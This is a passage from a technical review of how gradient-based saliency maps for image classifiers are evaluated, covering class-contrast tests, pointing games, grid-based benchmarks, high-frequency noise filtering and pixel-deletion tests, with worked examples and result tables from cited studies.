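For maps of logits, part of the correlation may also be unrelated to the choice between classes. In the four-pixel classifier from the earlier softmax-shift example, the logit gradients of classes 1 and 3 are (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with a correlation of −0.30. Adding (0, 0, 0, 5) to the weights of every class raises the correlation to 0.91 without changing the probabilities for any image. Two classes can therefore look nearly indistinguishable in a test on logit gradients because of a component that the softmax removes.

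Excitation backpropagation, which sends a signal down through positive weights only, shows how much a shared component can matter in practice. Rebuffi and colleagues found that its maps for the two classes had a correlation close to 1. The contrastive version subtracts the map of an artificial "not this class" unit, whose weights are the class's weights with their signs reversed. Subtracting this map brought the correlation closer to zero than for any other method they compared. Neither group tested the contrastive gradient in the same way.

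Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations at each layer of a network. Accuracy generally rose with depth, so features nearer the input are less informative about the class. This helps explain why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers. Grad-CAM gives an activation map the same weight at every position, so if an early map responds to both cats and dogs, the heatmap for "tiger cat" will cover both.

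The same argument does not apply to input gradients. The activations at the input are the pixel values, which are the same for every class, but the backward signal starts from the chosen class and can take a different value at every pixel. Rebuffi and colleagues measured the weakening in the network's features, not in its gradient maps, so their result does not show that the gradient loses class information as it is propagated back to the input.

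### Patches that drive a single class

A photograph of a corgi gives no guarantee that the network uses different pixels for "corgi" and "spider". Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, raise this objection and avoid the problem by having the network generate its own test images. They start with an image of random noise, keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels in two patches. Patch a should produce a high output for class a, and patch b for class b. To keep patch a from affecting class b, they add a penalty to its objective:

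[F_b(both patches) − F_b(patch b only)]²

F_b is the network's output for class b. The penalty is zero if removing patch a does not change F_b. A matching penalty applies to patch b and class a. A good explanation should highlight patch a for class a and patch b for class b.

Khakzar and colleagues score the switch by taking the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel:

(sum of min(A_a, A_b) over both patches) / (sum of A_a over patch a + sum of A_b over patch b)

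A_a and A_b are the maps for the two classes. The score is 0 if the map switches completely and 1 if the two maps are identical. Suppose each patch is a single pixel, the map for class a has the values 3 and 2, and the map for class b has 2 and 3. The smaller values at each pixel sum to 4 and the larger values sum to 6, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

In another experiment they generated only patch a, which again had no effect on class b. For each image they measured how much the patch stood out from the rest of the map, once for class a and once for class b, then correlated the two measurements across images. The table compares their results with the correlations from the photographs. Lower is better in every column.

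| Method | Most and least likely class (Li and colleagues) | Two patches (Khakzar and colleagues) | One patch (Khakzar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.050 |

In the examples with two patches, Khakzar and colleagues saw gradient maps shift only slightly towards the correct patch. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67, because the smaller of two such numbers averages a third and a single one averages a half. With a more skewed (exponential) distribution, they would score 0.5. The gradient's 0.469 is close to these values, so it is weak evidence that the maps follow the patches. The correlation between two such noise maps would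 be zero on average.

The experiment is also stricter on gradients than it may seem. The penalty ensures that removing a whole patch leaves the other class's output unchanged, but it does not constrain the effect of small changes. For instance, an output of x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so removing the input by moving it from 1 to 0 changes nothing, yet the slope at x = 1 is −1. A gradient map for class b that highlights patch a may therefore correctly show that slight changes there would move the output for class b, but it would still mislead someone who wanted to know what produced that output.

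Plain gradients did better when Li and colleagues changed the task along with the class. They pasted objects such as aeroplanes into scenes such as icebergs, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The object should affect the first network's output but hardly affect the second's. With ResNet-50, the gradient map's average value on the object was 0.090 for the object classifier and 0.019 for the scene classifier. With VGG-16, the values were 0.105 and 0.018.

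For the scene classifiers, they also compared the importance of the object's region with that of the same region before the object was added. The gradient map gave the region more importance with the object than without it in only about 0.5% of cases, whereas random maps would do so in half. No other method they tested did as well. These results show that gradients can reflect what a network has learned to ignore. But the results come from comparing two networks with different weights, which is an easier test than comparing two classes of one network. Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods varied with the training settings, and they doubt that the ranking carries over to other datasets.

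### The two likeliest classes

People seldom need to know why a corgi is not a spider. They are more likely to ask about the class that came second. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, base their test on this comparison. For each photograph they compute a map for each of the two likeliest classes, select the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measure what fraction of these pixels the maps share. They then use a statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to check whether the median overlap is below 50%. A method passes if the data rule out a median of 50% or more. (A related measure, the Random Logit score, compares the predicted class with one chosen at random.)

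Williamson and colleagues ran the test on six methods that make heatmaps from activation maps, not on input gradients. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with DenseNet-201 but failed with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. When they took the heatmap from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM failed there too, as did three of the other methods.

Grad-CAM thus fails this test with most networks, although Li and colleagues reported a nearly perfect correlation of 0.013 for it. The choice of classes probably explains much of the difference, since the two most likely classes are often similar and may depend on the same part of the photograph. The heatmap's low resolution may add to the overlap. With ResNet-50 it has only 7 by 7 cells, so the brightest 5% of the image covers an area of two or three cells around the peak. Two heatmaps that peak at the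 same place will share most of this area even if they differ elsewhere.

The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, also called CASE, passed with all four networks. It starts from the gradient g of a class at a late layer and computes the average gradient ḡ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part of g that points along ḡ:

g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

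If g is (3, 1) and ḡ is (2, 0), this leaves (0, 1). The procedure removes what similar classes have in common, so some of the low overlap comes from the procedure itself. A low overlap also doesn't mean that the selected pixels are important. On VGG-19, LayerCAM, another heatmap method, failed the overlap test, but masking the brightest 5% of pixels in its heatmaps lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE.

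It would be risky to guess from these results how input gradients would do. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels overlap by about 5%, far below the 50% threshold, so a grainy map could pass simply because its brightest pixels rarely coincide with those of another grainy map. Li and colleagues found that when they added slight noise to the image and kept the class the same, plain gradients changed more than the maps from any of the other six methods. Interpreting a low overlap between two classes would therefore also require measuring the overlap between two maps of one class on nearly identical images.

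### Pointing at objects

The pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a map is right, which comparing two maps cannot do. It uses photographs in which people have marked the objects. For every class in a photograph, a program finds the strongest point of that class's map. It counts a hit if the point lies on an object of that class and a miss otherwise. The score is hits / (hits + misses). In a picture of a horse and its rider, a map that always peaks on the horse scores a hit for "horse" and a miss for "person".

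In the experiments of Li and colleagues, input gradients scored 0.536 and Grad-CAM 0.754, again averaged over two datasets and two networks. Rebuffi and colleagues got higher scores on PASCAL VOC by taking gradients at an intermediate layer. With ResNet-50, the best layer scored 83.9%. But many of these photographs show one large object in the middle, and always pointing at the centre scored 69.6%. On a harder subset, where the object was smaller and the picture contained at least one other class, the best layer scored 70.3% and pointing at the centre 42.4%, so the gradient's advantage was larger where the class mattered more.

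The pointing game uses only one pixel of each map. It also penalises evidence outside the object, as with the butterfly on its leaf. Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised people partly by the horse or motorbike they were riding, so a faithful map for "person" could peak on the motorbike and count as a miss.

### Four photographs in a grid

Placing whole photographs side by side avoids the need for boxes around objects, because the background of each photograph then counts as part of the correct area. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced this version, the grid pointing game, in 2021. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used it to compare methods on ImageNet with VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with a probability of at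 least 0.99 on their own. The network processes the whole grid and outputs one logit per class. For each class in the grid, the score of a map is

L_i = (sum of A⁺ over cell i) / (sum of A⁺ over the whole grid)

Cell i holds the photograph of that class, and A⁺ is the map with its negative values set to zero. If the positive values sum to 6, 2, 1 and 1 in the four cells, and the first cell is the correct one, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. A map with all its positive values in the correct cell scores 1. A map that spreads them evenly scores 0.25, as does random noise on average.

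The gradient methods did poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and found positive values almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) later extended the comparison to seven networks, including the much deeper ResNet-152, with the same outcome.

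Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored higher when Rao and colleagues computed the maps at deeper layers, treating everything below the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing. At the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is normally computed, both methods matched Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the network's final layers.

The plain gradient didn't improve in the same way. In a ResNet, the network averages the last activations over all positions before it computes the logits:

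S_c = w_c · (1/N) Σ_u a(u) + b_c

Here a(u) is the vector of activations at position u, N is the number of positions, and b_c is a constant. The gradient with respect to a(u) is w_c/N at every position, so the map is uniform and the score is exactly 0.25. Multiplying by the activations gives w_c · a(u)/N, the amount that position u contributes to the logit. For such a network, Grad-CAM uses the same products and differs mainly in setting negative totals to zero, so the two are expected to agree. With VGG-11, the plain gradient at the last layer was noisy and only slightly stronger in the correct cell.

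### What the noise hides

A map can contain information about the class even if its grid score at the input is low. The score sums only the positive values, so negative values in the same area cannot cancel them. Suppose that the pixels in the correct cell alternate between 3 and −2, and those in the other three cells between 2 and −3. The score is then 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33, which is little better than the 0.25 expected by chance. If we first average each pair of neighbours, the correct cell has 0.5 everywhere and the others have −0.5, and the score is 1.

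Rao and colleagues found a similar effect in real maps. They blurred the input-layer maps of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input before scoring them. With VGG-11, both methods scored much better, and Integrated Gradients with the widest blur beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same grids more often after blurring, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a blur window 129 pixels wide.

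With ResNet-18, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the signals between layers around zero and so makes the signs of individual contributions less meaningful. When they repeated the test on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, blurring again did not consistently improve gradient times input.

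These results suggest that the noise in some gradient-based maps hides usable information about where the evidence for a class lies. Plain gradients were not blurred, so the conclusion is less certain for them. Blurring also loses detail, because a 129-pixel window covers more than half the width of each 224-pixel-wide photograph in the grid.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored well at every depth in the 2023 study with the rules that Rao and colleagues chose for their main comparison. In the convolutional layers, these rules pass relevance back through positive contributions only. The good result is surprising because Sixt and colleagues had shown that such rules converge towards one pattern whatever the class. A likely explanation is that the dense layers, where Rao and colleagues used a rule that includes negative contributions, have already directed the relevance to the correct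 cell. The convolutional layers then spread it locally, so it stays in roughly the right place even if its fine pattern no longer depends on the class. The score also favours such rules by counting only positive values. When Rao and colleagues varied how strongly the rules favoured positive contributions, the results changed considerably. Gairola and colleagues found that even the loss used to train the last layer affects grid scores.

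### Disconnecting the cells

The grid score treats every positive value outside the correct cell as an error. Rao and colleagues point out that this may be wrong, because the network receives the whole grid and can use any part of it. In their example, two dogs of different breeds are in opposite corners, and the network classifies each with high confidence when given its photograph alone. Rao and colleagues covered parts of the grid, recorded the change in one breed's logit, and found that both dogs affected it. A map that highlights both dogs is therefore faithful to that logit, but it gets a lower grid score for highlighting the other dog.

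Choosing confidently classified photographs doesn't prevent this. If a photograph has a logit of 12 for its own breed, 7 for another breed, and much lower logits for all other classes, its own breed gets a probability of 0.993. The photograph passes the 0.99 filter even though it may contain plenty of evidence for the other breed, such as fur and a muzzle.

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network to know which pixels could matter. In DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The logit for the photograph at the top left cannot depend on any pixel in the other three cells, so any importance a method assigns to those cells is certainly wrong. They also put a second photograph of the same class at the bottom right, to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

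DiPart is a less artificial variant. The network processes the whole grid, but each head pools only the outputs at its own cell's position. Some pixels just across the border can still affect the result, because each output depends on an area of the image that may extend into the next cell. The scores were nearly the same as with DiFull.

DiFull largely reversed the ranking from the ordinary grid. The gradient methods, including the plain gradient, were almost perfect. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It applies a single weight to the whole of each activation map, even where the actual gradient is zero, so a feature that affects the output at the top left is also highlighted at the bottom right.

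Gradients succeed on DiFull by definition, since the derivative with respect to a pixel that has no effect is zero. They would score equally well for the wrong class, because a head connected only to the top-left photograph has zero gradient elsewhere for every logit. DiFull therefore exposes a real fault in Grad-CAM but gives no evidence that gradients distinguish between classes. DiFull's guarantee is also not absolute for every method. LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and Rao and colleagues note that one could build an equivalent network in which LRP assigns relevance to disconnected cells.

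### Shared evidence and random maps

The example of the two dogs is also relevant to tests that keep one photograph and change the class. Williamson and colleagues mention the tiger shark and the great white shark, which share many visible features. If a network's logits for both species depend on the fins, faithful maps of those logits should both highlight the fins. A large overlap is then a fault only if the maps are meant to show why the network chose one species over the other. A test that requires different maps without specifying this purpose will penalise some faithful explanations of logits.

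These tests also have the opposite weakness, because a program that outputs random noise can pass them as easily as the randomisation test if it uses the class name as its seed. Its maps for the most and least likely classes have a correlation of about zero, which is the result Rebuffi and colleagues wanted. The brightest pixels for the two most likely classes overlap by about 5%, so the program also passes the test of Williamson and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling a low correlation necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The program does fail the grid test, because its maps score about 0.25 with both the ordinary network and DiFull.

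For plain gradients, the correlation of 0.461 shows that the map changes with the class, but the poor grid scores at the input show that its positive values mostly fail to single out the right photograph. Even a map that scored 1 on the grid could reveal little about the network. If it filled the correct cell with an even grey, it would not show which features of the photograph the network used, and a person might be unable to name the class from it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that even DiFull does not test whether the values inside a cell are correct.

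## Pixel-level detail and high-frequency noise

The plain gradient has separate values for every pixel, so it should show fine detail. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers 50,176 positions, while Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 grid of 49 values, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Programs usually enlarge this grid by interpolation, which smooths the edges of the blocks but adds no information. Most of the gradient's extra detail looks like noise, however, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

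### Fine detail and fine distinctions

People also call an explanation fine-grained when it shows what distinguishes similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. This is different from pixel-level detail. The contrastive heatmap that highlighted a spoonbill's neck was coarse, but it showed what distinguished the bird from a flamingo. An explanation could also trace every hair on a husky without showing why the classifier preferred "husky" to another breed.

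In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the second meaning. They distinguished questions about a class ("Why husky?") from questions about a group ("Why dog?"), and questions about one target from comparisons ("Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"). They formed the groups using WordNet, a database of word meanings, with at least five ImageNet classes in each.

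The scores summarise how probabilities change as the 10% of pixels that a map ranks highest are blacked out, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. One score uses a map of the evidence for the second most likely class over the most likely one, and measures how far ahead the most likely class remains. Another compares a class with the rest of its group, a third measures the drop in probability for a whole group, and a fourth compares two groups. The table shows the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Higher scores are better.

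| Method | Class against class | Class against its group | Whole group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The winning method, which three of the benchmark's authors helped develop, combines gradients from several layers. Score-CAM weights activation maps by using each as a mask on the image, and GradientSHAP averages gradients between the image and a set of baselines. Elisha and colleagues did not test plain gradients, but the most similar method they tested, Integrated Gradients, came last on both convolutional networks. They attribute this to maps that scatter importance over regions common to many classes. The methods with the most pixel-scale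 detail thus did worst at showing what distinguishes similar classes.

A weakness of the class-against-class score is that a map marking only irrelevant background would also leave the most likely class ahead in the early steps. The columns measure different quantities, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The higher scores in the last two columns therefore don't support Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. By the published formula, the whole-group score averages the drop over at least five classes whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so it cannot exceed 0.2, and a score of 46 can't be a percentage.

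### Gradients that change between similar images

One reason for the speckle may be that gradients in deep networks change abruptly from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted up and down like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

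They explain this by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Then half the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. Over L layers, the share of the first input's open paths that are also open for the second is

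(1/2)^L

With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so this share is also the correlation between the two gradients. For ten layers it is about 0.001.

A residual network, such as ResNet-50, has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation in a residual network with L layers falls as (3/4)^L, which is about 0.06 for ten layers. With batch normalisation, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. Their theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 for a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, or 0.7 if the network also scales each layer's added contribution to a tenth.

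This does not fully explain noisy saliency maps. The theorems cover networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The theorems also concern how the gradients of different inputs relate, whereas the visible noise is variation between neighbouring pixels in the gradient of one input. For example, a linear classifier with random weights has a gradient map that looks like static but is the same for every image.

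Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a small random perturbation, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and recorded a trained network's gradient with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values along the way. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the path correctly. Yet the three derivatives changed sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

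Such fluctuations, like the small ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to a training loss, can change the slope a great deal while hardly changing the output. The slope at one point is then a poor guide to how the output responds to a visible change in the image. Smilkov and colleagues therefore argue that a local average of gradients is more meaningful than a single gradient, and SmoothGrad approximates such an average.

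The evidence for this argument is weaker than the pictures make it seem. Smilkov and colleagues plotted the derivatives for only one pixel in one image. For SmoothGrad, they recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, a level they chose by looking at the maps. This is at least ten times as strong as the noise in the plot, and averaging over such a large neighbourhood may remove real differences between images as well as meaningless fluctuations. They concede that the maps could be sharper for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others. The method worked best on objects against a uniform background. Adding noise to the training images also gave cleaner maps, consistent with the later results on robust training, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked better than either alone.

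Averaging makes SmoothGrad's attributions slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient's, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the random noise pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixel's value will be above 1 in about 16% of the copies. The gradients at these out-of-range copies introduce noise that averaging more copies cannot remove. In a simple experiment, *AdaptGrad* put the share of this noise at up to 12.6%.

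### Checkerboards from pooling

Some of the fine pattern comes from how networks shrink an image between layers. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each window. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value. If the window is 2 by 2 and the incoming gradient is 1, that position receives 1 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each position 0.25.

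A strided convolution, which moves its filter more than one pixel at a time, can have a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. Even if all the weights and backward signals equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced these patterns through ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Fine patterns in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed almost the same jumps, so the architecture can produce them without any learning. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the fine patterns considerably, though some remained, perhaps because of strides. In VGG-16, max-pooling added more of them with a stride of 2 than with a stride of 1, but increasing the stride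 to 4 made little further difference.

These patterns are part of the exact derivative, although Muzellec and colleagues call them artefacts. If the value at a position is not the largest in its window, a small enough change to it has no effect through that window. A larger change could make it the largest, but the gradient does not reflect this.

### Filtering out high frequencies

To measure how much fine pattern a map contains, Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form a few broad bands across the image, and high-frequency waves form many narrow ones. They averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions and 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to these averages. A steep downward slope means the maps consist mostly of broad shapes, and a slope near zero means they contain a lot of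 fine pattern.

Gradient-based maps had much more strength at high frequencies than maps from methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Grad-CAM maps were in between. Part of this difference is due to design, because a method that covers a whole patch and assigns the effect to all its pixels cannot produce detail finer than the patch.

To reduce high-frequency noise, FORGrad removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before any further processing. It selects the cut-off separately for each network and method by trying values from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to 0, and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The score is the average probability of the class while pixels are added to an empty image in order of importance (insertion), minus the average probability while pixels are removed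 from the photograph in that order (deletion). The maps were then evaluated on another 1,280 photographs.

The cut-offs can be very low. In their example with gradient times input, the best value was 10 cycles per image, so the shortest remaining wave is about 22 pixels long, with one light and one dark band of about 11 pixels each. The filtered map is finer than a 7 by 7 heatmap but has lost nearly all its pixel-scale detail. At a cut-off of 5, the maps became too diffuse to read.

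| Faithfulness score before and after filtering | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

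Filtering improved the plain gradient's score a lot on ResNet-50 but very little on the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. On ResNet-50, the filtered gradient still scored below unfiltered Grad-CAM (0.31) and RISE (0.41), a method that averages the effects of many random masks. However, it took only 0.9 seconds to produce maps for 100 images, compared with 626 seconds for RISE.

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same score that they report. They used different photographs for the two steps, so this is not circular, but it favours filtering because they could always leave the gradient unchanged. Results on other measures were mixed. The filtered gradient changed less than the unfiltered one when they added noise to the image (0.53 against 0.67, where lower is better). But filtering did not improve μFidelity, which correlates a map's values with the effect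 of removing random sets of pixels (0.39 against 0.40).

In a version of the test that replaced missing pixels with random noise, filtering improved the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score, where lower is better, went from 0.08 to 0.09, so the filtered map was no better at identifying the pixels whose removal destroys the prediction. One plausible reason only insertion improved is that, with a smooth map, the test inserts connected patches in which the network can recognise an ear or a wheel, rather than isolated dots.

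Muzellec and colleagues tested whether a map can score well just by being smooth. They placed a smooth blob at a random position and made a second map by scattering the blob's pixels over the image. The blobs scored −0.02 and the scattered pixels 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the plain gradient, so smoothness alone does not produce a high score. But the control does not rule out that smoothing a map already roughly in the right place raises its insertion score by connecting scattered pixels. On μFidelity, the scattered pixels scored 0.31 and the blobs 0.14. This bias towards fine patterns may explain why filtering did not improve μFidelity scores.

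### Sparsity, entropy and object masks

Two simpler measures describe how a map distributes its importance. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a single pixel has everything. For n non-negative values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) a_i / (n Σ_i a_i)

For the four-pixel map (0, 0, 0, 1), only the last term is nonzero, and G = (8 − 5)/4 = 0.75. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) also have an index of 0.75, because sorting the values discards their positions. If the classifier relies only on the fourth pixel, the first map is right and the other two are completely wrong, although all three are equally sparse.

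Entropy has the same limitation. Let p_i be the share of the total importance at pixel i. The entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which is 0 bits for any map with a single bright pixel and 2 bits for any map with four equally bright pixels and no others. Low entropy, like a high Gini index, means a map is concentrated.

Neither the Gini index nor entropy can distinguish meaningful detail from speckle. Muzellec and colleagues pair smooth blobs with scattered dots that contain the same values in different places, so both members of each pair have the same Gini index and entropy. The Fourier measure can distinguish them, but it cannot show whether a fine pattern is correct.

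Comparing a map with an object mask, an outline drawn by a person, takes into account where the map's high values fall. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used two such measures. One is relevance rank accuracy, which for a mask of K pixels is the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask. If the mask covers only the fourth of four pixels, the map (0, 0, 0, 1) scores 1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0. A random map's average score is the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

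They tested 11 networks on chest X-rays of COVID-19, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. Each network sorted images into two classes. They trained every network three times and computed maps for 200 test images each time. The table gives the rank accuracy of plain gradients for the smallest and largest network of each family.

| | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
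|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a random map | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.283 | 0.352 | 0.033 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.265 | 0.356 | 0.028 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.293 | 0.343 | 0.023 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.018 |

Plain gradients beat a random map in every row, but often only slightly, even though most of the networks classified the COVID-19 and pet images almost perfectly. Neither larger networks nor pretraining on ImageNet consistently helped. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 0.331 to 0.367 on the pet images but lowered it from 0.288 to 0.247 on the COVID-19 images.

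Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons of network size across all five explanation methods and both measures. The largest network was best in 11. In another 31, the sizes differed significantly, but a smaller network matched or beat the largest. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the effects were small. These results are consistent with the theory of shattered gradients, because ResNets have skip connections and batch normalisation, which should make gradients decorrelate slowly with depth.

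Their other measure, dual-polarity precision, accounts for sign by averaging the share of positive values inside the mask and the share of negative values outside it. Plain gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.500 for every network and dataset, and Cedro and Chlebus treat 0.5 as the result of random allocation. But a map far from random can get the same score. If 90% of the positive values and 90% of the negative values are inside the mask, the score is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. A gradient that concentrates on the object while alternating between positive and negative therefore looks random on this measure. Gradients should alternate like this where the sign depends on whether a feature is lighter or darker than its surroundings.

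Masks also don't measure pixel-scale detail, since a uniform grey shape that exactly fills the mask gets perfect rank accuracy. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax classifiers may rely on parts of the X-ray outside the annotated region, so the low scores on pneumothorax may be due to the classifiers rather than the explanations.

### What a filter discards

Muzellec and colleagues infer from another experiment that the high frequencies are uninformative. They used the gradient to predict how the output responds to a small change ε in the image:

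f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Filtering the gradient barely increased the error of this prediction. Replacing the gradient with zeros, its own entries shuffled, or random noise increased the error much more.

How far this result extends depends on the changes ε. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradient entries of 3 and −2, and a filter replaces both with their average, 0.5. If both pixels become brighter by 0.01, both the full and the filtered gradient predict that the logit rises by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. If the first becomes brighter by 0.01 and the second darker by 0.01, the full gradient predicts a rise of 0.05 and the filtered gradient predicts none. For waves in general, a filtered gradient predicts the effect of smooth changes exactly as well as the original does, but it has no information about the effect of fine ones.

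Standard classifiers respond to fine changes, as adversarial examples show, and a filtered map would hide this sensitivity. It could also hide ordinary features. If a classifier recognised cats by the weave of a blanket, and the threads were only a few pixels wide, a cut-off of 10 cycles per image would remove the pattern and leave at most a smooth patch over the blanket. Two similar breeds may differ mainly in fur texture, so losing pixel-scale detail can also make a map worse at separating similar classes.

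The noise is thus a property of the model, and it becomes misleading when people read the map as a guide to larger changes. Some of the speckle may stay the same across nearly identical images, while the rest changes with every slight alteration. The stable part shows a fine pattern that the network responds to over at least a small range. The changing part is of little use to anyone trying to understand a photograph, and it is probably substantial, since Li and colleagues found that slight noise altered plain gradients more than any other maps they tested.

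Averaging over copies with very weak noise would reduce the fine pattern that changes between copies and keep the pattern that is stable, whereas a spatial filter removes both. On ResNet-50, filtering raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness score from 0.23 to 0.37, which means that much fine pattern had survived the averaging. Some of it may remain because the number of copies was limited. If someone suspects that a classifier relies on a fine texture, averaging over weak noise is the safer choice, because a filter with a low cut-off would remove evidence of that texture.

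## Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a saliency map is to remove its highest-ranked pixels and measure how well the classifier then performs. Plain gradients have done badly on several such tests. In some experiments, the pixels with the largest gradients were even less useful than those with the smallest. But removing pixels also changes an image in ways unrelated to the map, and attempts to correct for this have introduced other problems.

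### Deletion, insertion and unfamiliar images

The deletion test, which Muzellec and colleagues used to score filtered gradients, removes pixels from most to least important and averages the probability of a class along the way. A photograph has no empty pixels, so "removing" one means giving it a neutral value, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the probability should fall quickly. Suppose a program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The average of the five values is 0.28. With a worse map, the values might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.52.

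For the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blank or blurred image, Li and colleagues score a map by the average gain over the starting image:

(1/N) Σ_i [f_c(I_i) − f_c(I_0)]

Here f_c is the output for class c, I_0 is the starting image, I_i is the image after i steps, and N is the number of steps. A higher score is better.

Both tests can be run without paying people for annotations. But a classifier trained on whole photographs may fail on an image with thousands of grey dots because the image is unlike its training data, regardless of which pixels are missing.

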